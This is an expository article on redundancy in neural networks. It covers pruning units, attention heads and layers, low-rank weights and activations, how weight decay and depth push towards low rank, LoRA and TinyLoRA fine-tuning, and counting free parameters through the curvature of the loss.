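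Even with these growth factors, most of the units added to a wider network can be non-prunable. If 20 of 1,000 units are prunable and the number grows by a factor of 3.5 when the width doubles, the wider network has 70 prunable units out of 2,000, and 950 of the 1,000 additional units are not prunable. Casper and colleagues found that the number of non-frivolous units also grows with width, though more slowly. The number of frivolous units also increased with width when they trained networks to memorise random labels, where there is no pattern to learn, so this growth does not show that a network has found a rule that generalises. In *Sparse Transformer*, the share of dead units in a language model also rose with width.

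### Removing attention heads

Researchers have mostly looked for redundancy in transformers by removing a component and measuring the effect on performance. In the classic study of attention heads, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the outputs of chosen heads to zero in an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and in BERT, an early language model with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

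Removing a single self-attention head from the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations got better. Most layers still worked with a single head. The clearest exception was the last layer of the attention that connects the translation to the source sentence. Reducing it to its best head lowered BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations, by 13.56 points from about 36.

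Michel and colleagues also removed many heads at once. They ranked all heads by how strongly the loss reacted to a small change in each head's strength, and removed the lowest-ranked first. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. More than 90 per cent of the heads had looked dispensable when tested one at a time. The difference may arise because small losses add up, or because some pairs of heads can each make up for the loss of the other, so that the model can lose either but not both.

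Training also seems to produce the spare heads. During the first two passes through the data, removing heads from a smaller German-to-English model lowered its performance in proportion to the number removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, removing up to 40 per cent of heads left the model with 85 to 90 per cent of its score.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for why models can spare some heads. It identifies heads, for example in the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B, that put most of their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text, and argues that they absorb attention that has nowhere useful to go. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector of the first token doesn't depend on anything that follows. Like the tanh unit with an incoming weight of zero, a head that attends only to this token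 is redundant, because it adds the same vector at every position and a constant elsewhere in the network could replace it. Real heads of this kind aren't perfectly constant, though, and models trained with the opening marker do substantially worse when it is removed. A single such head may be dispensable even if the model relies on having somewhere to put unneeded attention.

### Removing whole layers

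Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives:

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

If a layer's addition f_ℓ is small compared with x_ℓ, the next layer would receive nearly the same input without it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used this to choose which layers to remove. They measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each block of n consecutive layers, deleted the block with the smallest angle, and connected the layers on either side. They could then train the model a little further to repair the mismatch at the join, an optional step they call healing.

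Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The fall came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the Llama-2 family, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models. Deeper layers were generally the easiest to remove, except for the last. After healing, deleting the deepest layers other than the last worked almost as well as choosing the block by angle.

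The last layer is a special case because of its feed-forward part. *ShortGPT* (2024) removed components of the last layer of Llama2-7B and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions of the next token get worse. Removing the layer's attention raised perplexity only from 7.60 to 7.65, but removing its feed-forward part raised it to 12.35. *ShortGPT* suggests that this component acts as part of the final step that turns vectors into predicted tokens.

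Despite the flat MMLU scores, other measures from the same experiments contradict the idea that half of Llama-2-70B is surplus. The loss on next-token prediction rose steadily with every layer removed, even after healing. Accuracy also fell from the start on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deeper layers might matter for reasoning, or that pruned models might go astray whenever they have to write many tokens before answering. They tested the second explanation by having the model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer, and accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. This favoured the first explanation, though even the unpruned model scored only about 43 per cent in this format, against 69 per cent when it answered directly.

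Newer work has mostly confirmed that reasoning fails first, and in models built for reasoning it fails after fewer layers are removed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, studied Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write long chains of reasoning and normally do better when allowed to write more. With two or three layers removed, Qwen3-8B lost most of this benefit, and its accuracy levelled off however many tokens it could use. Removing just one layer substantially damaged s1.1-7B. MMLU accuracy declined only gradually over the same range. The results for removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B are less consistent. In one comparison its accuracy collapsed on AIME24, a competition mathematics test, but in the main experiments it still benefited from longer reasoning. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so it is a noisy measure.

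The pruned models often got stuck in loops. One s1.1-7B model with a missing layer correctly found the prime 17 and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility. Further training on 10,000 worked examples helped the models that had lost two or three layers, but they still performed far worse than the originals, and the gap widened as the token allowance grew.

Long chains of steps would magnify even slight damage. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 0.1 per cent of steps, it completes 500 steps without one about 61 per cent of the time. If the rate is 1 per cent, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time. But accumulated errors can't be the only cause, because pruned models also fail at tasks that take only one step. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested models on sums such as (7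 + 5) − 6, which require only a single digit as the answer. With a quarter of their layers removed, the models' average accuracy fell to 29 per cent, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Removing particular layers also damaged the ability to close brackets in computer code. Pruning harmed the summarising of news articles much less.

To give the pruned models a good chance of recovery, Shrestha and colleagues trained them on answers generated by the unpruned originals. Llama-3.1-8B regained about 91 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but at best about 63 per cent on tasks that require writing out a solution. In an even more favourable test, they retrained all the remaining parameters on GSM8K's training problems.

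| Work | Model | Layers removed | Held up | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | up to about half | MMLU | GSM8K and HellaSwag, from the first removals |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | two or three | MMLU, slow decline | gains from longer reasoning |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | multiple-choice tests, about 91% retained | GSM8K: 79.3% before, 51.5% after retraining |
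| Shrestha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | not compared here | GSM8K: 89.4% before, 65.2% after retraining |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 25% | not compared here | GSM8K: 46.1% before, 11.3% after retraining |

More training might close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, which was made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. It kept only about half of the original model's score on GSM8K. Minitron's developers did report better results after additional stages of training on mathematics, code and instructions, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible. But if recovery takes that much data, the remaining layers are probably relearning the lost skill, so recovery would be only weak evidence that the removed layers were redundant.

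Which parts of a model are redundant also depends on its task. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examined language models adapted to turn a text into a single vector for search. Attention layers were more important in these models than in models that generate text. When a model took its vector from the last token, removing attention layers left it unable to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, while removing feed-forward layers did much less damage. This is probably because information from the rest of the text can reach the last token only through attention.

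A model's effective size in layers therefore depends on the task and on how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Llama-2-70B behaves like a model of about half its depth on MMLU, but every layer makes some difference to its next-token prediction.

### Removable parts and free parameters

Removal experiments don't measure degeneracy directly. Degeneracy concerns settings near the trained one, while deleting a layer amounts to a single large jump to a setting that may be far away. A part can be removable although its parameters are not free. Take a unit that computes 0.01·ReLU(x−1) on inputs between 0 and 3. Deleting it gives a behavioural loss of about 0.00009, so almost any test would call it prunable. But raising its outgoing weight by 1 gives a loss of about 0.89, exactly as it would for a unit whose outgoing weight was 1 to begin with. The small weight is close to zero, but the function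 depends on it as sharply as on a large one. (The incoming weight and bias do have more room, since the small outgoing weight dampens their effect.)

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so would train the remaining parts to compensate. The paper also found that late feed-forward layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next token, which can offset changes made earlier in the network.

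A tiny network shows how such a backup can work. Its input s is 0 or 1, and the correct output is s. A main unit outputs m = s, a later unit outputs ReLU(s − m − 0.1), and the network adds the two outputs. While the main unit works, the later unit's ReLU receives −0.1 and outputs 0, so the unit is dead on these data. If the main unit fails and m becomes 0, the later unit outputs 0.9 when s = 1, so the network's output falls only from 1 to 0.9. Deleting only the later unit doesn't change the network's output, but deleting both units makes it 0 for every input.

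The main unit's parameters aren't free in this network. If its outgoing weight falls from 1 to 0.95, the output for s = 1 also falls to 0.95, because the shortfall is too small to trigger the backup. Once the weight reaches 0.9, the output stays at 0.9 however much further the main unit weakens. The loss therefore rises near the trained setting and then levels off. A local measure such as curvature counts the main unit fully, although the network can nearly do without it, and doesn't count the silent backup at all.

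In real models the repair is also incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and in several other models. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later components. The experiment replaced the head's output with its output on a different text and recorded how far the score fell. If no other part of the network reacted, the fall would equal the direct effect, so a smaller fall means that other parts compensated for the rest. If a head had a direct effect of 2 and the score fell by only 0.5, the repair would be 1.5.

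Many heads in later layers showed this kind of repair, but removing one still lowered the score by a small but noticeable amount. This fall understates what the head was doing. It also depends on which other heads are still present, so adding up the results of single removals doesn't show how many heads a model could lose.

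## Low-rank weights, activations and updates

Deleting units, heads and layers only reveals redundancy when whole components are unnecessary. In a low-rank weight matrix, the redundancy is spread over all the entries, so far fewer numbers can describe the matrix even when every unit is needed.

Researchers who call a trained network low-rank may mean that its weight matrices have low rank, that the activations or gradients in a layer vary in only a few directions, or that fine-tuning (further training on a new task) changes the weights by a low-rank matrix. One of these can be true without the others, and they have different consequences for effective size.

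### What rank counts

The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix W, with m rows and n columns, into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. For an input x, the component of Wx along each uᵢ is σᵢ times the component of x along vᵢ. The σᵢ are the singular values, which are nonnegative and listed from largest to smallest. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values.

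A matrix of rank r is the product of an m by r matrix A and an r by n matrix B, which together have r(m + n) entries. As with the two matrices of an attention head, one can replace A by A·g⁻¹ and B by g·B without changing the product. The r² entries of g are therefore surplus, which leaves

r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r)

independent numbers. For m = n = 4,096 and r = 64, this is 64 · 8,128 = 520,192, about 3 per cent of the 16,777,216 entries of the full matrix. Storing A and B as they stand takes slightly more, 524,288 numbers. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that storing two factors saves space only if r is below mn/(m + n), which here is 2,048.

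A low-rank matrix doesn't necessarily have free parameters. The 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are all 1 has rank one, so three numbers are enough to describe it. But if the inputs vary in both dimensions, changing any of the four entries changes the output, and the behavioural loss has curvature in all four parameter directions.

A low-rank product does free parameters when the network stores its two factors separately. Suppose an attention head has token vectors of length 4,096 and value vectors of length 128, and W_O, W_V and their product all have rank 100. The two matrices contain 1,048,576 parameters. If the inputs vary in every direction and every part of the head's output matters, the loss has curvature in 100 · (8,192 − 100) = 809,200 directions, compared with 1,032,192 for a head of full rank 128. The difference comes from 28 dimensions of the value vectors that are always zero and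 that W_O multiplies by zero. Changing only W_V or only W_O in these dimensions leaves the product unchanged. Changing both alters the product by an amount proportional to one change times the other, so the effect doesn't appear in the Hessian.

### One spectrum, several ranks

Singular values of trained matrices are rarely exactly zero, so researchers use softer counts. The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square:

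(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The entropy-based effective rank starts from each singular value's share of the total, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and equals

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, both measures give r. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, use a third measure, the fraction of the singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95 per cent of the sum of them all.

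These measures can differ greatly. One example is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose singular values decay slowly, as σᵢ = 1/√i, from 1 to 1/64.

| Measure | Result for σᵢ = 1/√i |
|---|---|
| Rank | 4,096 |
| Singular values needed for 95% of the sum | about 3,700 (a fraction of 0.90) |
| Entropy-based effective rank | about 3,140 |
| Stable rank | about 8.9 |

The stable rank is low because squaring shrinks the many small singular values relative to the largest. Yet the nine largest singular values account for only about 32 per cent of the sum of squares, and the 64 largest for about 53 per cent. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best rank-64 approximation would therefore lose 47 per cent of the mean squared output. An "effective rank" of nine means very little unless the measure is named.

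### Why weight decay lowers the rank of a product

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of all squared parameters to the loss. The penalty on a single parameter w is λw²/2, and its slope, λw, approaches zero as w does, so the penalty shrinks w but rarely makes it exactly zero.

If the network instead stores w as a product ab, the penalty becomes λ · ½(a² + b²). Because (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative, ½(a² + b²) is at least |ab|, and the two are equal when |a| = |b|. The smallest possible penalty for a given w is therefore λ|w|. Its slope stays at λ however small w gets, so a product that lowers the loss too little goes all the way to zero.

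For a product of two matrices, the same reasoning applies to each singular value. The pair of factors with the smallest penalty splits each singular value σᵢ equally, giving √σᵢ to each factor. The total penalty is then λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), where the sum in brackets is the nuclear norm. Penalising the nuclear norm removes small singular values, much as penalising |w| removes small numbers.

This argument assumes that training finds the cheapest factors, and for single numbers one can check that it does. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss contributes the same amount to the rate of change of a² as to that of b², so it cancels from the difference. What remains is

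d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

and any imbalance dies away exponentially. Kobayashi and colleagues prove the matrix version for any differentiable loss, provided that the weights stay bounded. The pressure towards low rank therefore begins long before training has converged.

They also give an exact solution for a network of two linear layers whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For a target singular value s, a sufficiently wide network learns s − λ, or zero if s is below λ, while a single matrix learns s/(1 + λ). With targets of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and λ = 0.4, the product of the two layers has singular values 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so its rank is three. The single matrix has about 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29 and 0.14, so its rank is still five.

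Large language models are usually trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient individually and shrinks the weights in a separate step. Kobayashi and colleagues extend their result to AdamW only under simplifying assumptions, so the evidence for real models has to come from experiments.

In a ReLU layer, the nonlinearity is between the two matrices, so the argument applies to units instead of singular values. Ignoring the bias, rescaling a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a can reduce its penalty to a minimum of λ‖w‖‖a‖. Weight decay therefore tends to remove whole units that contribute little.

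### Why depth has a similar effect

Gradient descent can favour low rank in deep networks even without weight decay. Suppose that a singular value w is the product of N equal factors, one per linear layer, and that the loss is ½(s − w)². Applying the chain rule to each factor gives

dw/dt = N · w^(2 − 2/N) · (s − w)

With one layer, the middle factor is 1, so w approaches every target at the same relative speed. With two layers, the right-hand side is 2w(s − w), so w grows slowly while it is small and speeds up as it grows.

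If two directions in a two-layer network have targets of 1 and 0.1 and both start from w = 0.001, the stronger one is halfway to its target at t = 3.5 and the weaker one at t = 23. At t = 10 the stronger direction has almost reached its target while the weaker one has reached only 7 per cent of its own, so the product of the weight matrices is close to rank one. A third layer widens the gap. At the same distance from its target, a singular value of 0.5 grows 500 times as fast as one of 0.001 with two layers, and about 4,000 times as fast with three.

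If training continues and the data require the weak direction, the network eventually learns it. Depth affects the final rank if training stops early, or if many matrices fit the data and the loss reaches zero before the weaker directions have grown. The starting weights must also be small. Kobayashi and colleagues cite several earlier works showing that small starting weights lead deep linear networks to low rank, though transformers are not linear. (Arguments from the volume of parameter space also predict a preference for simple solutions, by a different route.)

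### The weights of trained transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay only on the attention layers. The ranks of both attention products fell as decay increased. They were noticeably lower at 0.1, the strength reported for GPT-3 and Llama 2, than without decay. Perplexity hardly changed. With feed-forward decay at 0.1, it was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at a strength of 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of about 0.03.

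For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they could examine only the finished weights. The two factors of each attention product were nearly balanced, and the penalty on them almost equalled the nuclear norm. This is good evidence that weight decay penalised the nuclear norm during training. It doesn't show how far the rank fell, because a head with 128 equal singular values can be just as well balanced. Such a product also has low rank by design, because its rank can't exceed the length of the value vectors.

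Most individual weight matrices in trained transformers are not low-rank. *SMoA* (2026), drawing on earlier measurements, describes them as numerically close to full rank, with a long tail of singular values above the noise. According to *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization*, directly cutting off the small singular values causes large errors in the vast majority of cases.

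The tail could still be leftover randomness from the starting weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tested this by dividing the singular values of each matrix by size into ten equal groups and setting one group at a time to zero. In the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, the smaller values mattered less but still contributed. In the matrices that lead into and out of the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths.

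The paper's explanation depends on the shape of these matrices. The singular values of a square random matrix extend almost down to zero, but those of a 3,072 by 768 random matrix are all at least about a third of the largest. A much smaller value after training suggests that training reduced it, and that reduction is part of what the network has learned.

Most of the evidence contradicts the claim that trained weights are generally low rank, but some feed-forward matrices can lose small singular values without harm, and may even benefit. Kobayashi and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others in which reducing the rank of feed-forward matrices after training improved a language model's reasoning, while doing the same to attention matrices mostly hurt.

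### Activations that span few dimensions

Even if a matrix has full rank, it may receive inputs that vary in only a few directions. Write f_j(x) for the output of unit j in one layer, and count the bias as the weight of an extra output fixed at 1. Unit i of the next layer receives

p_i(x) = Σ_j W_ij f_j(x)

Suppose the outputs are linearly dependent, so that some numbers c_j, not all zero, satisfy Σ_j c_j f_j(x) = 0 for every input in the data. Replacing W_ij by W_ij + t_i c_j then changes p_i by t_i · Σ_j c_j f_j(x), which is zero. Each unit i of the next layer has its own t_i, which can take any value. Each linear dependence therefore frees as many parameters as the next layer has units, as Bushnaq and colleagues show.

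In the ten-parameter example, unit 2 always outputs twice as much as unit 1, so 2f₁ − f₂ = 0. Because the network has a single output, this dependence frees one parameter, the trade between the two outgoing weights. The dead unit gives a second linear dependence, f₃ = 0, which frees its outgoing weight.

Wider networks can have many more free parameters of this kind. Suppose a feed-forward layer has 3,072 units and writes its result into token vectors of length 768. If the units' outputs span only 2,000 dimensions, there are 1,072 dependences, which free 1,072 · 768 = 823,296 parameters, or 35 per cent of the outgoing weights. The symmetries of the architecture free far fewer.

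Real activations are seldom exactly dependent, so the count again requires a tolerance. Let σ be the root-mean-square size of the activations along a direction of length one. Moving a unit's incoming weights by δ along this direction changes the unit's sum by about δσ. This changes the behavioural loss by about δ²σ², if the rest of the network passes the change on at roughly the same size. The weights can therefore move by about √ε/σ before the loss exceeds the tolerance ε. Bushnaq and colleagues propose treating directions with σ below √ε as free. For ε = 0.01, these are directions in which the activations are typically smaller than 0.1.

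However, a nearly free direction can't always be removed safely. If σ = 0.01 and the next layer multiplies this direction by a weight of 100, raising the weight to 101 would change the sum by only 0.01. Deleting the direction would remove a contribution of about 1, which could ruin the output.

Several papers report that activations are closer to low rank than weights are. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* finds high-rank weights and low-rank activations in current language models. *Lillama* (2024) measures the same contrast, and *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) cites earlier work by Yu and Wu for it. These comparisons usually measure rank by the number of directions needed to capture most of the variance. The remaining directions may still be large compared with √ε, so a low rank in this sense does not give a reliable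 count of free parameters.

A weight matrix can have high rank even when its activations have low rank. For example, the 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix has full rank, but if all its inputs lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, some matrix of rank 64 gives exactly the same outputs. *Lillama* and other compression methods find such substitutes by minimising the average difference between the two matrices' outputs on sample data.

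With weight decay, low-rank activations should eventually lead to low-rank weights, because decay shrinks the part of a weight matrix that acts on directions absent from the data. This can be very slow. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step shrinks that part by 0.003 per cent, so about 5 per cent of it is left after 100,000 steps. The nearly full rank of trained weights therefore does not rule out many free directions.

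How low the rank can be also depends on the data. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that low-rank inputs to an attention layer produce attention matrices that are close to low-rank, while high-rank inputs, which are typical of text and images, produce attention matrices that can't be compressed. The paper also compressed Chronos, a transformer that forecasts time series, and cut its memory use by 81.4 per cent without loss of accuracy.

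The same work finds that the rank of the activations tends to grow from layer to layer, partly because of the nonlinearities. For example, the units ReLU(x), ReLU(x−1) and ReLU(x−2) share a single input, so their incoming weights form a matrix of rank one. But as x ranges from 0 to 3, their outputs are linearly independent and so span three dimensions.

### Gradients that span few dimensions

A similar argument applies to the gradients that flow back from the output. Write F for the network's output. By the chain rule,

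∂F/∂W_ij = (∂F/∂p_i) · f_j

Suppose some numbers c_i satisfy Σ_i c_i · ∂F/∂p_i = 0 on all the data. If each sum p_i shifts by a small amount proportional to c_i, the effects on the output cancel. Adding c_i t_j to each W_ij produces such shifts, with one number t_j for each unit of the preceding layer. The Hessian of the behavioural loss has no curvature along any of these directions.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these directions may not be truly free. Dependent activations leave the next layer's sums unchanged however far the weights move, but when gradients are dependent, the sums change and only the first-order effects of that change cancel.

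If a unit with the squared ReLU, ReLU(z)², has an outgoing weight of 1 and its incoming weights and bias have all shrunk to zero, then z = 0 on every input. The slope of the squared ReLU is zero at that point, so the gradient vanishes. Raising the bias to t adds t² to the output and t⁴ to the behavioural loss, which is 0.0001 for t = 0.1 but 1 for t = 1. Because t⁴ has zero second derivative at t = 0, the bias is free according to the Hessian, although the function depends on it.

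### Intrinsic dimension and LoRA

The third use of "low-rank" concerns the change in the weights during fine-tuning. It grew out of research on intrinsic dimension, which Li and others introduced in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They restricted training to a few random directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random d × k matrix, and training adjusts only the k numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k for which training still reaches a chosen level of performance, such as 90 per cent of what training all d parameters achieves.

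A three-dimensional example shows why random directions can suffice. If a task imposes one equation on three parameters, its solutions form a plane, and almost any line through the starting point hits that plane. If it imposes two equations, the solutions form a line, which a random plane through the starting point would almost certainly hit but a random line would miss. In this idealised case, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of independent equations, whatever the number of parameters. Real solution sets are curved, and the nearest intersection may be too far away for training to find.

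Aghajanyan and others later used the same idea to explain why fine-tuning language models works so well. Their θ₀ was the weights of a pretrained model, instead of the random numbers used when training from scratch, so the intrinsic dimension covers only what the model still lacks for the task rather than everything the task requires.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the update differently. It leaves a pretrained matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

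W′ = W + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. (Some versions multiply BA by a constant.) B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 1, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across all the adapted matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, this comes to about 2.5 million at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, according to Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*.

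When LoRA matches full fine-tuning, it shows that some low-rank update is good enough, but unrestricted fine-tuning may still produce an update that isn't low-rank.

### Fine-tuning with a handful of numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the update much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the r largest singular values of each weight matrix, with their directions, and trains only how to recombine them:

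W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the pretrained matrix, and each P_i is a fixed random r by r matrix, with r = 2 in the main experiments. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Because many matrices can share the same v, the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and the successful ones become more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved as follows on six sets of mathematics problems.

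| Trained parameters | Average score (%) | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The scores for no training and for full fine-tuning come from earlier work by other researchers, so the shares are approximate. The best-known result is 91 per cent on GSM8K with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent, from the earlier work, in another, so the gain is either 15 points or about 3.

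With so few parameters, training on written solutions did much worse than reinforcement learning. In the GSM8K experiment that started from 76 per cent accuracy, training 120 parameters gave 95 per cent with reinforcement learning but 84 per cent with written solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on written solutions has to absorb every detail of their wording, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each answer was right, which is at most one bit per answer. With 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, the total is at most 90,000 bits. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can retain at most 208 bits.

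Kulkarni and colleagues tested a slightly different version of TinyLoRA on ten models and found that the effect depends heavily on the model family. Reinforcement learning with up to four parameters changed the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.9 points. LoRA at rank 32 raised the GSM8K scores of Llama and Mistral by about 19 points, so these two models could improve much further, but apparently not along a few random directions. Morris and colleagues had also found Llama models less responsive than Qwen, and suggested that Qwen may have encountered similar problems during pretraining.

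Kulkarni and colleagues also compared the effect of such a small update under two ways of choosing tokens. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 64.9 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 88.0 per cent when it always chose the most likely token. Training four parameters on a separate set of mathematics problems raised the score with random choice by 8.4 points and lowered the score with the most likely token by 1.1. On this test, the update seems mainly to have made the model give its most likely answer more reliably, with no sign of new mathematical ability.

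The measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the training method. When only two parameters were trained, reinforcement learning left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on GSM8K unchanged on average, measured with the model always choosing the most likely token. Optimising this score directly, by trying different values of the two parameters, raised it by 27.3 points, though results varied widely between random subspaces. Reinforcement learning, which optimises accuracy on randomly sampled answers, had therefore missed much better settings in the subspaces.

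### Why a small update says little about the pretrained model

Imagine a network that contains two large subnetworks, one that answers briefly and one that reasons step by step, and a single parameter s that selects between them:

f(x) = (1 − s) · f_brief(x) + s · f_reasoning(x)

Changing s from 0 to 1 transforms the network's behaviour, so the intrinsic dimension of this fine-tuning task is one, whether each subnetwork has a thousand parameters or a billion. Morris and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that the model may already contain the knowledge needed for the task, so that only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

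The 208 bits of a 13-parameter update describe the new model only in combination with the pretrained weights, from which TinyLoRA also takes the directions U and V. A low-rank update also does not make the weights low-rank. Adding a rank-one matrix changes the rank of a weight matrix W by at most one, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of full rank still has rank at least 4,095 afterwards.

Morris and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is that larger models have already learned more of what the task requires. Treating the size of the update as a measure of the whole network's effective size would imply that larger models are effectively smaller, which is less plausible.

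## Counting directions by the curvature of the loss

Dead units, synchronised units and linearly dependent activations all leave some parameters free to vary, but adding up their counts may include the same free direction more than once. The curvature of the behavioural loss gives a single count that covers all three, without our having to know in advance where the free directions are.

### Curvature from output gradients

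Write r(x) = f_θ(x) − f_θ\*(x) for the difference between the outputs of a changed network and the trained one on input x. The behavioural loss is then

L_B(θ) = (1/n) · Σ r(x)²

Let ∂ᵢf(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to parameter i. Differentiating the loss twice gives

∂ᵢL_B = (2/n) · Σ r(x) · ∂ᵢf(x)

∂ᵢ∂ⱼL_B = (2/n) · Σ [ ∂ᵢf(x) · ∂ⱼf(x) + r(x) · ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf(x) ]

At the trained setting the two networks are identical, so r(x) is zero on every input and the last term vanishes. The Hessian is therefore

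H_ij = (2/n) · Σ ∂ᵢf(x) · ∂ⱼf(x)

Each entry is an inner product, up to the factor 2/n. It multiplies the output's sensitivity to parameter i by its sensitivity to parameter j on every input and adds up the results. (With several outputs, the sum runs over those too.) For a move v in parameter space, the formula gives

vᵀHv = (2/n) · Σ ( v₁∂₁f(x) + … + v_d∂_df(x) )²

The expression in brackets is the first-order change in the output at x. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so a direction has zero curvature exactly when moving along it leaves every output on the data unchanged to first order. The rank of H is therefore the number of linearly independent functions among ∂₁f, …, ∂_df.

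For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This weights the outputs differently, but the argument stays mostly the same.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) derives the same kind of formula for the ordinary squared training loss of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network at a global minimum. But if the network still makes errors, the term with r(x) remains and can make the curvature negative. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues found in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2019) that about 10 per cent of the curvatures were negative at the end of training in small ReLU networks that could not quite fit their random training data. The behavioural loss can't have negative curvature at the trained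 network, because its smallest possible value is zero and the trained network attains it.

### Three directions out of ten

In the ten-parameter example, let s(x) be 1 for inputs above the kink at x = 1 and 0 for inputs below it. On inputs between 0 and 3, the output has these derivatives:

| Parameter | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | x·s(x) | 0.5·x·s(x) | 0 |
| Bias | s(x) | 0.5·s(x) | 0 |
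| Outgoing weight | (x − 1)·s(x) | 2(x − 1)·s(x) | 0 |

The derivative with respect to the offset c is 1 everywhere. All ten derivatives are linear combinations of the three functions 1, s(x) and x·s(x), so the rank of the Hessian is 3.

This count requires at least one input below the kink and two above it. If all the inputs lie between 1 and 3, s(x) always equals 1 and only two independent functions remain, because the data lie on a straight line. If all the inputs lie below 1, the rank is 1. Adding several inputs above 10 would activate unit 3 and raise the rank to 5.

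*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) connects this rank to functional dimension. The rank on a fixed set of inputs equals the functional dimension on that set, and the functional dimension at a parameter setting is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs can produce. The example therefore has a functional dimension of 5, although inputs between 0 and 3 give a rank of only 3.

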